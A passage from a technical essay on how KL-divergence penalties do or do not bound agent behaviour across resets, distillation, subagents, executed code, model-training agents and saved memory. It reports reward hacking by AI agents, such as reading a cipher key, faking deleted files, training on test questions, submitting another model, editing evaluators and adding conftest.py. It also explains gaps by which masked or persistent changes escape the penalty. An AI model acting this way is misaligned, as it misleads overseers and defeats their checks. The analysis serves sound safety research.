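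Ivison and colleagues also lightly checked the trained 9-billion-parameter model for reward hacking and found two clear cases. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a cipher's secret key by a mathematical attack, but it imported the key from the program's internal data instead. In its reasoning, it called this solution cheating and planned to fix it, but then submitted it on the grounds that the instructions didn't forbid reading the key.

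In the other case, the agent had to sort financial documents and extract the figures from the invoices. It accidentally deleted the originals, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the summary by hand. It reasoned that the grader would probably check only the final state of the files.

Both attempts scored zero, so the hacks didn't raise the model's results. Without a matching run at a higher β, nobody can tell whether an anchor would have prevented either hack. Earlier experiments give little reason to think a small β would have helped much.

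### A theoretical case for moving the reference

A developer could also keep a strong KL penalty but move the reference during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why this can work better than a fixed reference. The analysis uses a model's *coverage*, the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible answer. A base model that gives the best answer one time in five needs five attempts, so training has plenty of good examples to reinforce. But training can make the best answer rarer even while the average reward rises.

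Suppose a model gives the best answer 20% of the time, for a reward of 1. It gives a nearly equal answer 70% of the time, for a reward of 0.95, and a worthless one the other 10%, for a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.865. In the simplest version of this training, each answer has a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. An update changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. The best answer's score rises by 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027, while the common answer's score rises by 0.7 × 0.085 = 0.060. The common answer's score rises so much more that the best answer becomes slightly less likely.

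The effect in this example is tiny, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem where it is very large. The base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training makes that answer exponentially rare before the policy recovers. The collapse gets worse the closer the policy has to get to the highest reward, and the number of updates needed also grows exponentially. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

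A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't solve the problem. A strong penalty keeps the policy from ever getting close to the highest reward. To get within 0.01 of it, the penalty coefficient β has to be on the order of 0.01 or less, and a penalty that weak noticeably corrects the policy only after the probability of the best answer has fallen almost to zero.

The proposed solution is to penalise divergence strongly but keep resetting the reference. The policy trains near the current reference, the result becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. For simplified models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of features, Huang and colleagues prove that the resources needed for training with resets depend on the base model's coverage, not on how badly coverage deteriorates during training. They cite ProRL and DeepSeek's reasoning models as recipes that use resets, and analyse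 the method behind the earlier Kimi models, K1.5 and K2, as an implicit version of the same idea. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied that method separately and concluded that it isn't simply a KL penalty with a moving reference, so the theory may describe Kimi's training only loosely.

Resets undo much of the safety benefit of a strong penalty. After a reset, the next round multiplies probabilities that already include the factor exp(r/β) by that factor again. If every round reaches its optimum, k rounds at β produce the same policy as one round at β/k.

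In the earlier example, a hack earns a reward of 1 and honest attempts earn nothing. If the original model uses the hack once in a million attempts, a fixed reference with β = 0.1 holds it to 2.2% of attempts. If the reference is then reset to the trained policy and training runs for another round at the same β, the policy hacks 99.8% of the time. A developer who reads only the reported β would see no change, and each round looks well regularised on its own.

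The theory isn't meant to address this. It takes the reward as given, so the best answer is the one that scores highest, even if it's a hack. It also treats a complete answer as a single action, which suits a model that solves a problem in one go better than an agent that uses tools.

### Distillation as a pull towards teachers

Some recipes that drop the anchor bring fixed models back in the last stage of training. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can wear away skills from an earlier stage, and Zhipu AI repairs this damage in GLM-5 with *on-policy distillation*. The policy writes its own answers, and a *teacher*, a saved version of the model from the end of an earlier stage, supplies the probability that it would have given each token. Zhipu AI reuses the loss from the reasoning stage but replaces the advantage with

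A_t = log [π_teacher(y_t) / π(y_t)]

The advantage is the log ratio from a divergence penalty with its sign reversed. Training makes a token less likely if the policy gives it a higher probability than the teacher does. The advantage averages to −KL(π ‖ π_teacher) over the policy's own text. This stage resembles the original penalised objective with the reward removed and a teacher in place of the reference, so the best policy is the teacher itself.

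The divergence also runs in the direction the safety argument requires. A token that the policy has adopted but the teacher would almost never produce gets a large negative advantage, whereas the common form of penalty in the loss limits how strongly training pushes against such a token.

Moonshot ended Kimi K3's training in a similar way. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the release, describes nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then distilled all nine into one model. *D^3-MOPD*, a paper on scheduling this kind of training, explains that the student generates its own rollouts and is trained, in each domain, to reduce its divergence from that domain's teacher. Some domains stop improving early while others keep improving, so a fixed mixture of tasks wastes computing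 time.

During this stage, the teachers serve as anchors, but how much safety they provide depends on how the developers made them. GLM-5's teachers include models trained by reinforcement learning with no KL term. If one of them had drifted 25 nats from the model the developers originally trusted, a student that copied it perfectly would also be 25 nats away and would have any hack the teacher had learned.

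Distillation could also undo some harm. If one teacher dates from before the agent training and still refuses dangerous requests firmly, training the student on such requests with that teacher should bring the refusals back. But this works only if the prompts include such requests, and Zhipu AI takes its prompts from the sets it had already used for reinforcement learning.

Even on tasks that do come up, a small average divergence can hide a change in behaviour. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a model with one teacher for tool calls and another for direct answers. With a standard distillation method, the model became better at calling tools when the task required them, but also began calling them when it should have answered directly. The overall training losses didn't reveal the shift.

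## Are subagents inside or outside the penalty?

Subagents are usually outside the penalty. When developers train only the orchestrator, a divergence penalty can apply to the instructions it writes for subagents, but not to the work the subagents do in response. Developers who train both could penalise both, but two detailed descriptions of such training give objectives with no KL term. Leaving subagents out doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as they follow the same policy whichever orchestrator calls them, but developers often change the subagents.

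### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning, according to Chenchen Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of work up to May 2026. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but neither company has disclosed whether it trains its models to coordinate them.

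K2.5's orchestrator has two special tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe its role. The other gives a task to a subagent, which works in its own context and returns a single message. According to Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, one run can involve up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, with no predefined roles. Chenchen Zhang reports that the later K2.6 goes up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

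Moonshot updates only the orchestrator when it trains Kimi K2.5. The subagents are frozen earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), and the objective excludes their tokens. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, calls their outputs "environmental observations", which puts them in the same class as search results.

Moonshot froze the subagents to avoid unstable training and the difficulty of assigning credit. Some subagents may do badly even when the final answer is right, or well when it is wrong, so rewarding them all based on that answer gives a noisy signal. Freezing them still doesn't make it possible to tell what starting a subagent contributed. As Chenchen Zhang points out, ordinary rollouts don't include the same run without that subagent for comparison.

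The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Moonshot added it because orchestrators tended to do everything themselves. An orchestrator can hack this reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot lowers the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training.

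Suppose each term ranged from 0 to 1 and both weights started at 0.1. An orchestrator that solved a task alone would receive a reward of 1. If it delegated, solved the task and had 80% of its subtasks finished, it would receive 1.18. A failed run with the same delegation would receive 0.18. By the end of training, the reward would depend only on the result.

Moonshot also limits runs by *critical steps*, a measure of elapsed time. Each stage of a run counts as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If an orchestrator takes one step to start 100 subagents and each takes 15 steps in parallel, the run has about 1,500 steps in total but 16 critical steps. The limit encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, but it barely restricts the subagents' total work.

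Delegating to subagents raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 60.6% to 78.4%. Some of that gain comes from handling long contexts better, since a single agent that cleared its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9%.

Moonshot rewards delegation directly, and a divergence penalty may be too small to offset that reward. Suppose the reference would start subagents in one run out of 100. A policy that always starts them adds 4.6 nats of divergence, which at β = 0.001 lowers the reward by 0.0046. A bonus of 0.1 is more than 20 times as large. K2.5's loss has no anchor, so it doesn't impose even that small penalty. By contrast, *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) describes a controller whose reward includes a penalty for using other agents.

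### One delegation, token by token

Suppose the online shop's orchestrator tells a subagent to compare this year's refunds with the payment provider's records and correct any that don't match. The instruction is 60 tokens long. The subagent then reasons, searches, runs programs and reads their output, which comes to 50,000 tokens including its report:

| Text | Written by | Tokens | Treatment in the orchestrator's training |
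|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Orchestrator | 60 | Mask of 1 |
| Reasoning and tool calls | Subagent | 8,000 | Not in the rollout |
| Tool results | Tools | 41,900 | Not in the rollout |
| Report | Subagent | 100 | Mask of 0 |

Only the instruction to the subagent can be penalized. At 0.05 nats per token, it adds 3 nats of divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.003 at β = 0.001. The penalty is the same whether the subagent gives up after three steps or rewrites 5,000 records.

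A single word can account for most of the divergence between the policy's instructions to a subagent and the reference's. If the reference would write "correct" in 2% of such instructions and "list" in the rest, and the policy writes "correct" 90% of the time, each use of that word adds 3.8 nats. The penalty would be the same for any equally unusual word, although this one changes the subagent's task from reading the accounts to editing them.

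Real systems can have even more lopsided ratios. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a lead agent has at most 10 turns but can start 10 subagents in each, with 20 turns apiece, so its 10 turns can lead to 2,000 subagent turns. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the only instruction Claude Sonnet 4.6 could give was which earlier version of a program to build on. Each choice started another round of coding by a subagent running MiniMax-M2.5, a different company's model.

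The bound on later events still covers the subagents' work, provided the subagents follow the same rule under both orchestrators. But the bound starts from the rate of harm under the reference orchestrator, which includes any harm the subagents cause.

The risk of damage also depends on the number of subagents. Suppose each subagent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of damaging the accounts, independently of the others. A reference orchestrator that starts two subagents would cause damage in 0.02% of runs, while a trained orchestrator that starts 100 would cause it in 1%. This fifty-fold rise could happen even if every instruction were ordinary, and a divergence of 0.03 nats is enough to permit it under the formula for the ceiling.

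The actual divergence would probably be larger, since the reference would rarely start 100 subagents. Still, much of the divergence should come from the first few delegations, because once the context contains 20, the reference is likely to assign high probability to another. The reference in the silent-teacher experiment similarly came to assign high probability to more silence.

### Four ways to train a team

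Systems differ in which agents they train. Moonshot froze the subagents. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains the orchestrator and the subagent together as separate models, while *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) describes a scientific assistant in which only the subagent learns. *Agent-as-Tool* (Yanfei Zhang, 2025) trains an orchestrator whose subagent is an OpenAI model.

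| Arrangement | Example | Whose tokens training uses | Whose tokens can carry a penalty, and towards what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen subagents | *Kimi K2.5* | Orchestrator's | Orchestrator's, towards its reference (K2.5 has none) |
| Both trained | Hong and colleagues, Mo and colleagues | Both | Both, towards their starting models (neither published objective has a KL term) |
| Only the subagent trained | *S1-NexusAgent* | Subagent's | Subagent's, towards its own starting model |
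| Another company's model as subagent | Yanfei Zhang | Orchestrator's | Orchestrator's, towards its reference |

### Frozen subagents

The guarantee works best when the subagents never change. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) starts its supervisor and subagents from the same base model and trains only the supervisor. If a developer used that base model as the reference, every agent in the untrained system would be a copy of the reference, and the supervisor's divergence would equal the divergence of the whole team.

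The KL reference can change even when the subagents stay fixed. *Look Back to Move Forward* trains the planner of an image-composing agent for five rounds, while the image generators and verifier it calls stay frozen. At the start of each round, a copy of the current planner becomes the new reference. As with the resets described earlier, the penalty limits how far the planner moves in each round but not how far it moves over all five.

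Frozen weights don't guarantee a fixed environment, because other parts of the system can change how a subagent responds:

- *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) freezes the agent that acts on websites and the one that manages memory. During testing, however, the memory itself keeps updating, so the same plan can lead to different actions later on.
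- *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) trains only a planner, while the other parts call a frozen model. To make training cheaper and more predictable, stored results replace live requests. A divergence measured with the stored results may not hold for a planner that makes live requests.
- *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) pairs a language model with a frozen game-playing subagent. A small network called a projector translates the subagent's view of the game into tokens for the language model, and training updates both the projector and the language model. The mask drops the translated tokens, so a KL term with the same mask would miss any change in what the projector passes on.

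Moonshot also changed K2.5's subagents, starting with small ones to save computing time and moving to larger ones later. It describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5. If they run on the finished model, they are not the checkpoints the orchestrator trained with.

Using the orchestrator's finished weights for the subagent too would create another gap in the penalty's coverage. Training on the orchestrator's tokens changes the weights they share, so it can also change how the subagent behaves. A penalty computed only on the orchestrator's text wouldn't measure that change, because the subagent's tokens were never in the loss. The self-search models described earlier have a similar gap.

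The simplest failure occurs when the developer upgrades the subagents after training. Suppose the shop's developer measured a divergence of 0.1 nats with the old subagents, and the reference orchestrator caused damage once in a million runs. The ceiling on the trained orchestrator's damage rate was then 1.2%. The old subagents gave up when the database refused a change, but the new ones are better at finding another way to make it. With them, even the reference orchestrator causes damage in 1% of runs. At the same 0.1 nats, the ceiling rises to 8%, although nobody has retrained the orchestrator.

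The 0.1-nat divergence may no longer be right either, because the new subagents write different reports, and the trained and reference orchestrators may disagree more about what to do after reading them. The developer can restore the guarantee by remeasuring both the divergence and the reference's rate of harm with the new subagents, but this would compare two orchestrators that both have the new subagents. Comparing the new system with the original trusted one would also require the divergence between the new and old subagents, summed over every subagent's run.

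### Training both together

Hong and colleagues start both agents from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model but update them separately, on different servers. The main agent plans and answers, while the subagent searches and reads web pages. The main agent's reward is based 90% on whether its answer is right and 10% on correct formatting. The subagent's reward is based 10% on formatting, 40% on whether the main agent's answer is right, and 50% on another model's judgment of the subagent's work.

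This split addresses the credit problem that led Moonshot to freeze its subagents. Too much weight on the final answer punishes a subagent for mistakes made elsewhere, while too much weight on its own work lets it improve in ways that don't help the team. On three sets of research questions, training both agents consistently beat training only the main one, and a single agent did worst. Moonshot's objection may still hold at a larger scale, since Hong and colleagues designed their training for about eight subagent calls per run, not 100.

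Their published objective clips each update relative to the previous policy and has no KL term, so each agent has a trust region but no penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. Mo and colleagues define a fixed reference model, but their published objective doesn't use it. Their code is built on verl, which can add a KL term through its settings, so the equation alone doesn't show whether their runs had one.

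A KL penalty would be fairly easy to add to Mo and colleagues' approach. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model acts as planner or worker depending on its system prompt. After each run, the software puts the planner's rollout and all the workers' rollouts into one batch, gives the workers the planner's advantage, and masks the prompts and tool results. The loss therefore includes a subtask's wording only in the planner's rollout and a worker's answer only in that worker's rollout. A KL term with the same mask would cover every token the model wrote, in either role, exactly once.

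Training both roles also made the system better at its task. On GAIA-text, a set of general research questions, it scored 42.6%, against 32.2% for a single agent trained in the usual way, and it made smaller gains on two other tests. But Mo and colleagues saw a weakness in how the planner handles reports. It sometimes noticed a problem in a worker's answer, dropped its objection and then followed a wrong lead. They suspect that this happens because the harness presents the worker's answer as a message from the user, whom the model has learned to please. A masked report can therefore have a lot of influence on tokens that do carry a penalty. (This is also one way for bad conduct to spread within a group of agents.)

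When both agents learn, neither has a fixed environment. The untrained orchestrator would have worked with untrained subagents, so the subagents' probabilities no longer cancel. The remedy is to count them as part of the policy:

D_total = D_orchestrator + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_n

where D₁ to D_n are the divergences over the text of each subagent's run, averaged over what the trained team does. Suppose the orchestrator diverges by 5 nats and each of eight subagent runs adds 10. The total is 85 nats. A developer who measured only the orchestrator would calculate a ceiling of 41% for a one-in-a-million event, when the true total allows 100%.

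The way training batches are built can also weaken a penalty on subagents. Runs use different numbers of subagents, so Hong and colleagues bring every run to eight subagent rollouts, duplicating some at random if there are too few and dropping some if there are too many. Suppose a developer added a KL term to those batches and each subagent rollout diverged by 5 nats. A run with two subagents would have a total subagent divergence of 10 nats and a run with 16 would have 80, but after the adjustment both would count as 40. Starting more subagents would therefore not increase their share of the penalty.

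### Training only the subagent

Some developers use a strong existing model for planning and train a smaller one to carry out the steps. *S1-NexusAgent* justifies this choice on the grounds that models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude already plan well, whereas calling tools correctly and recovering from errors involve recurring patterns that a small model can learn from limited data. Its developers therefore trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to write and run code, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning.

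The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) applies the pattern more broadly. In one system it describes, a seven-billion-parameter model learns to write search plans for a frozen model that produces the final answer. The trained model is a tool for the frozen one, and its reward depends on how well the frozen model performs.

A penalty in this arrangement applies to the subagent's reasoning, code and tool calls, with the subagent's own starting model as the reference. It doesn't cover the orchestrator's instructions because they are part of the subagent's prompt. In the shop example, the penalty would cover the 8,000 tokens in which the subagent decides what to change, but not the 60 tokens of instructions. The orchestrator needs no penalty because its weights haven't changed.

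The subagent's environment includes the orchestrator, which sets the subagent's tasks and determines how its report is used. Replacing the orchestrator therefore affects the guarantee in the same way as upgrading a frozen subagent. For example, a new orchestrator might assign file deletions when the old one assigned only summaries. The subagent's average divergence on summaries would then be a poor guide to its behaviour.

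Divergence also adds up over repeated calls. Each training rollout might cover one subtask and have a measured divergence of 2 nats. In use, the orchestrator may call the same subagent 12 times for one task, for a total of about 24 nats. A ceiling calculated for one subtask is therefore of little use for the whole task.

### Another company's model

In Yanfei Zhang's system, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model plans how to answer a question and passes smaller questions to GPT-4o-mini, which searches the web and returns a summary. The training objective includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but the penalty doesn't apply to the summaries. The listed training settings don't include the penalty's coefficient, β.

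Zhang masks the summary by replacing it with a padding token whose numerical representation is close to zero, rather than leaving it in the context with a mask of zero. If the replacement happens before the software computes the planner's probabilities, neither the policy nor the reference receives the summary as input for that computation. The penalty on the next stretch of reasoning would then compare the two models in a context that never occurs in use.

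Training this system on only 180 questions improved it modestly. On Bamboogle, the small test with mixed results in the earlier masking experiment, the share of exact answers rose from 60.0% to 63.2%. The planner was already fairly good before training, so much of the system's ability came from the outside model and the division of labour.

A developer who calls a model through another company's interface can't update the model's weights, usually can't compute its divergence from anything, and typically doesn't know whether the company used an anchor. The orchestrator's penalty can still support the guarantee if the outside model stays the same, but the company may replace or adjust it at any time.

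*ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains its orchestrator in a more varied environment. Each rollout offers a random selection from a set of tools that includes GPT-5 and models from Meta, DeepSeek, Google and others. The cancellation still works because the same random selection would apply to the reference. The measured divergence is an average over many combinations of subagents, so it depends less on any one of them, but it could still be misleading about a model added later.

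Many orchestrators also choose which subagents do the work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. The orchestrator specifies each subagent's role, underlying model, tools and starting text. It can choose from models made by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a trained orchestrator likewise writes each subagent's goal, context, list of tools and budget.

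The orchestrator's choices strongly affect performance. Gao and colleagues tested ten orchestrators that had the same models available as subagents and couldn't use tools or answer tasks themselves. GPT-5.4 achieved an average score of 50.5 as orchestrator, while Qwen3-30B-A3B achieved 25.2. The best available subagent model scored 24.4 on its own. A penalty on the orchestrator's text therefore applies to decisions with large effects, even though it doesn't cover most of the work.

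An orchestrator can choose a model at run time without breaking the fixed-environment assumption. The model's name is part of the orchestrator's own text, and the chosen model can respond by the same rule regardless of what selected it. The assumption fails when the same name leads to a different model, or when the list includes models that weren't there during the measurement. *E³-Orch* (2026) is designed to make such additions easy. Its orchestrator reads a short profile of each available agent's abilities, cost and tools, and developers can extend the pool. A developer who adds an agent knows that the earlier measurements are out of date, but may not find out when a company changes the model behind an existing name.

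## Is code that the agent writes and runs covered?

The penalty covers the code that the policy writes, but not what happens when the code runs. A script's tokens are penalised like the rest of the policy's text. Running the script produces no token probabilities to compare, and anything it prints has a mask of zero. A subagent differs because it generates tokens, which a developer could penalise by training the subagent too.

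### A search in 200 tokens

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks the agent to choose the discount, delivery fee, refund window and timing of reminder emails. The owner already has a forecasting program that predicts monthly profit for any combination of these settings. The agent writes a 200-token script that runs the forecast on a million random combinations and keeps the one with the highest predicted profit. The harness runs the script overnight and returns the winning combination in one line.

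Loops, function calls and running maximums are among the most common patterns in programming, so the reference model would assign a high probability to every line. At 0.05 nats per token, the script adds 10 nats to the divergence and the million forecasts add none, so the reward falls by 0.01 at β = 0.001.

Now suppose the forecast has a fault. For one combination in 100,000, it leaves refunds out of the costs and predicts a higher profit than any sound combination could earn. The chance that the search ends on a faulty combination depends on how many it tries:

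| Combinations tried | Chance of a faulty winner | Divergence from a random pick (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 12.8 |

The last column is log n − (n − 1)/n, the divergence between the best of n random candidates and a single random candidate when there are no ties. If the reference picked settings at random and the policy learned to name the best ones directly, the penalty would include those 12.8 nats. When the script makes the same selection, the penalty doesn't include them. Keeping the best of a million can make a combination up to a million times as likely as a random draw would, the same cap as a quantilizer with a q of one in a million.

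A single number in the script sets the size of the search. If the reference would usually write 1,000 but write 1,000,000 in 5% of cases, a policy that always writes 1,000,000 adds 3 nats of divergence. That change raises the chance of a faulty winner from 1% to almost 100%.

By comparison, a script that averages a column of sales figures opens a file, skips the blank rows, adds up the rest and prints the mean. With some error handling, it is also 200 tokens long, so at 0.05 nats per token it adds the same 10 nats. It selects nothing, and only one answer is correct.

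The KL term is the same for both scripts because its only inputs are the two models' probabilities for each token. It doesn't depend on how long a program runs, how many options it compares or which files it changes. If the policy started to favor variable names to which the reference model assigns low probability, the penalty would rise even though the program would do the same thing.

The probabilities depend on the request. If the owner had asked for an average and the policy had written a search, the reference would have assigned a low probability to the search's opening lines, and the penalty would have been larger. The penalty therefore gives some protection against programs that are odd for the task. But the owner asked for the best settings, and a search is the obvious way to find them. The bound on later events still holds, but it starts from the harm that the reference's own programs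 would do, and the reference would probably write much the same loop.

### Agents that train other models

Some agents now write and run the code that trains another model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Each agent received a base model (one that only continues text), a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. Its task was to make the base model do well on the test. It could choose the method, but the rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. The study used four base models and seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical advice.

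In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions. It wrote a training script and started it on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out at 38% after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file. With 48 minutes left, it changed a few characters in a command to raise the number of examples to 30,000 and started a final training run. The model's score on the HumanEval programming test rose from 0 to 37.3%. The agent took 104 turns in all.

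A penalty on the agent doesn't carry over to the model it trains. If the agent's developer had used an anchor, the agent's penalty would cover the tokens of the training script, but not how far the new model moves from its own starting point. The new model has an anchor only if the agent writes one into the script.

The agents mostly wrote training scripts without a divergence penalty. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers. The usual loss for this kind of fine-tuning has no term for divergence from the starting model, and in the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues, it caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Only agents running Claude models tried reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after fine-tuning. TRL, the library used in many of the fine-tuning scripts,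 sets GRPO's penalty coefficient β to 0 by default, so an agent that ran GRPO in TRL and kept the default would have trained without a penalty there too. One agent used direct preference optimization once, and the loss for that method does compare the model with a reference model.

The penalty for leaving the KL term out of a training script is very small. If the reference agent would include one in a fifth of its GRPO scripts and the trained agent never does, the divergence on that choice is 0.22 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.0002 at β = 0.001. A model trained with such a script could end up hundreds of nats from its base.

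These agents are improving quickly. In the first round, Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for their developers' released versions. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November 2026, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% when it trained Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for that model's official version.

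Developers also train models specifically for this work. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 practice tasks, had frontier models attempt them, and discarded the attempts that cheated or failed to improve the model. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining attempts raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0.

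### Cheating in ordinary-looking scripts

The filter for cheating was necessary. Rank and colleagues had a language model read each run's code and data pipeline, and it raised 23 flags across five agents for training on test material. Opus 4.6, the best performer, had the most, with 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Some of the offending code was ordinary. The test questions in BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, are labelled "train" on Hugging Face. Nearly every training script has a line that loads a dataset's "train" portion, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that line for BFCL. Rank and colleagues found that it had trained three of the four base models on the test questions, often apparently without identifying them as such. The line would also have been probable under a reference model, since the problem lay in the contents of a file on someone else's server.

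Other cases were more deliberate. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and in one case added "_custom" to the function names but left the problems unchanged. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. In an earlier version of the test, an agent running on OpenAI's Codex edited the evaluation software to raise its score.

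These cases don't measure a penalty's effect, because the agents were finished products and their developers haven't said whether training used an anchor. They do show how little text an agent needs to write to cause a problem. One line of code can load the wrong dataset, and the hours of training that follow produce no tokens to which the agent's penalty would apply.

### Search around a model that never changes

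In the training example, the agent's weights might at least have come from a run with a divergence penalty. Other systems get strong optimisation from a language model without training it. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists AlphaEvolve's improvements to data-centre scheduling, circuit designs and the code for multiplying matrices.

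A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator that scores programs. In the loop described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system puts some programs from its database into a prompt, and the language model proposes changes. The system then compiles and scores the new programs and adds only the top-ranked correct ones to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the evaluator determining which programs survive.

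Because the model's weights stay fixed, the policy and the reference are the same model. Every log ratio is log 1, so the divergence is zero however long the search runs. The prompts change as the search finds better programs, but the policy and the reference would receive the same prompts.

A simplified loop shows how much selection this leaves out. Suppose that in each round the model writes 100 variants of the current program, and the best one starts the next round. By the formula for the settings search, each round moves the result by up to 3.6 nats from what the model would have produced without selection. Over ten rounds, selection alone could move it by 36 nats.

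*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyzes 121 runs of four similar systems. The runs produced 10,672 programs for problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run used an off-the-shelf model and 100 rounds of search. The most common kind of edit was tuning a number.

They then took 36 programs from the middle of mathematics runs. A single model call picked out the adjustable numbers in each program, and a standard optimisation routine tried 24 sets of values. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. Of the 15 programs they compared with the best result of the whole run, 13 matched or beat it after this tuning. In one run on a geometry problem, the best program after 100 rounds with the language model scored 0.521, while an intermediate program from the same run reached 0.886 after the 24 tries. The settings script is therefore plausible.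 On these problems, a plain numerical search achieved much of what the later rounds of model-written edits did, and the model wrote nothing while the search ran.

In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points where a run had set a new record and gave a model the same prompt ten more times at each. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but its new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score. This suggests that a good part of the gain was already in the prompt that the search had assembled. If a developer trained the model inside such a loop, the prompt's tokens would be environment tokens, with a mask of zero.

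The same runs also overfitted to their evaluators. The researchers rescored 30 competitive programming runs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. This overfitting is a mild form of reward hacking, and it happened at zero divergence.

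The evaluator has to rule out the invalid solutions that people hope a penalty will prevent. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. An agent that writes its own search loop in an afternoon may not design the scoring rule carefully.

### What stays behind after the run

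A program can also save files that affect the agent's later behaviour. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* treats memory stores and libraries of saved skills as tools that improve while the agent's weights stay fixed. It reports that in retrieval tasks, adapting the tools can match the accuracy of training the agent, with far fewer examples. In such a system, most of the change in behaviour may come from changes to the saved files.

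Suppose the shop's agent writes a 40-token note in its memory file saying that refunds under $50 don't need the owner's approval. The reference would rarely write this, so the note adds 6 nats to that run's measured divergence. The harness then loads the note into each of the next thousand runs, where its tokens are masked out of the penalty. With the note in context, both the policy and the reference skip the approval step, so the log ratios at that step are close to zero. A developer who measured only the later runs would find little difference between the two models, because the comparison gives the reference a note it would rarely have written.

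A saved skill also shortens the text. Once the agent has stored its settings search under a name, it can run the million forecasts again with a call of perhaps five tokens, which cuts the penalty at 0.05 nats per token from 10 nats to 0.25. One line of about 20 tokens can schedule the search to run every night, producing 365 million forecasts in a year with no further tokens and no model involved. If the agent loosens a permission on the database, later runs no longer get the refusal that used to stop them. That raises even the reference's rate of harm, which is the starting point for the ceiling.

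These effects usually go unseen in training because developers discard the environment after each rollout. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the service that supplies isolated environments for training coding agents at Amazon. The service created 3.1 million environments for 122 training runs in two weeks. Files and background processes last from one command to the next. When the agent finishes, the trainer extracts its code changes, tests them in a separate environment and discards both environments. A background process that the agent left running therefore affects neither the reward nor any later rollout, although on the shop's own server it would still be running the next morning.

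Yan and colleagues also show that it is hard to clear up all of an agent's changes. Amazon sometimes reuses test environments, and the standard commands for undoing code changes don't restore them fully. The service therefore checks installed packages, home directories, the time zone and running processes against a record made at the start, and it retires each environment after at most eight uses. An earlier agent got past its tests by adding a file called conftest.py, which the testing software loads automatically, so the trainer now leaves such files out of what it extracts.

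### What the penalty on code is still worth

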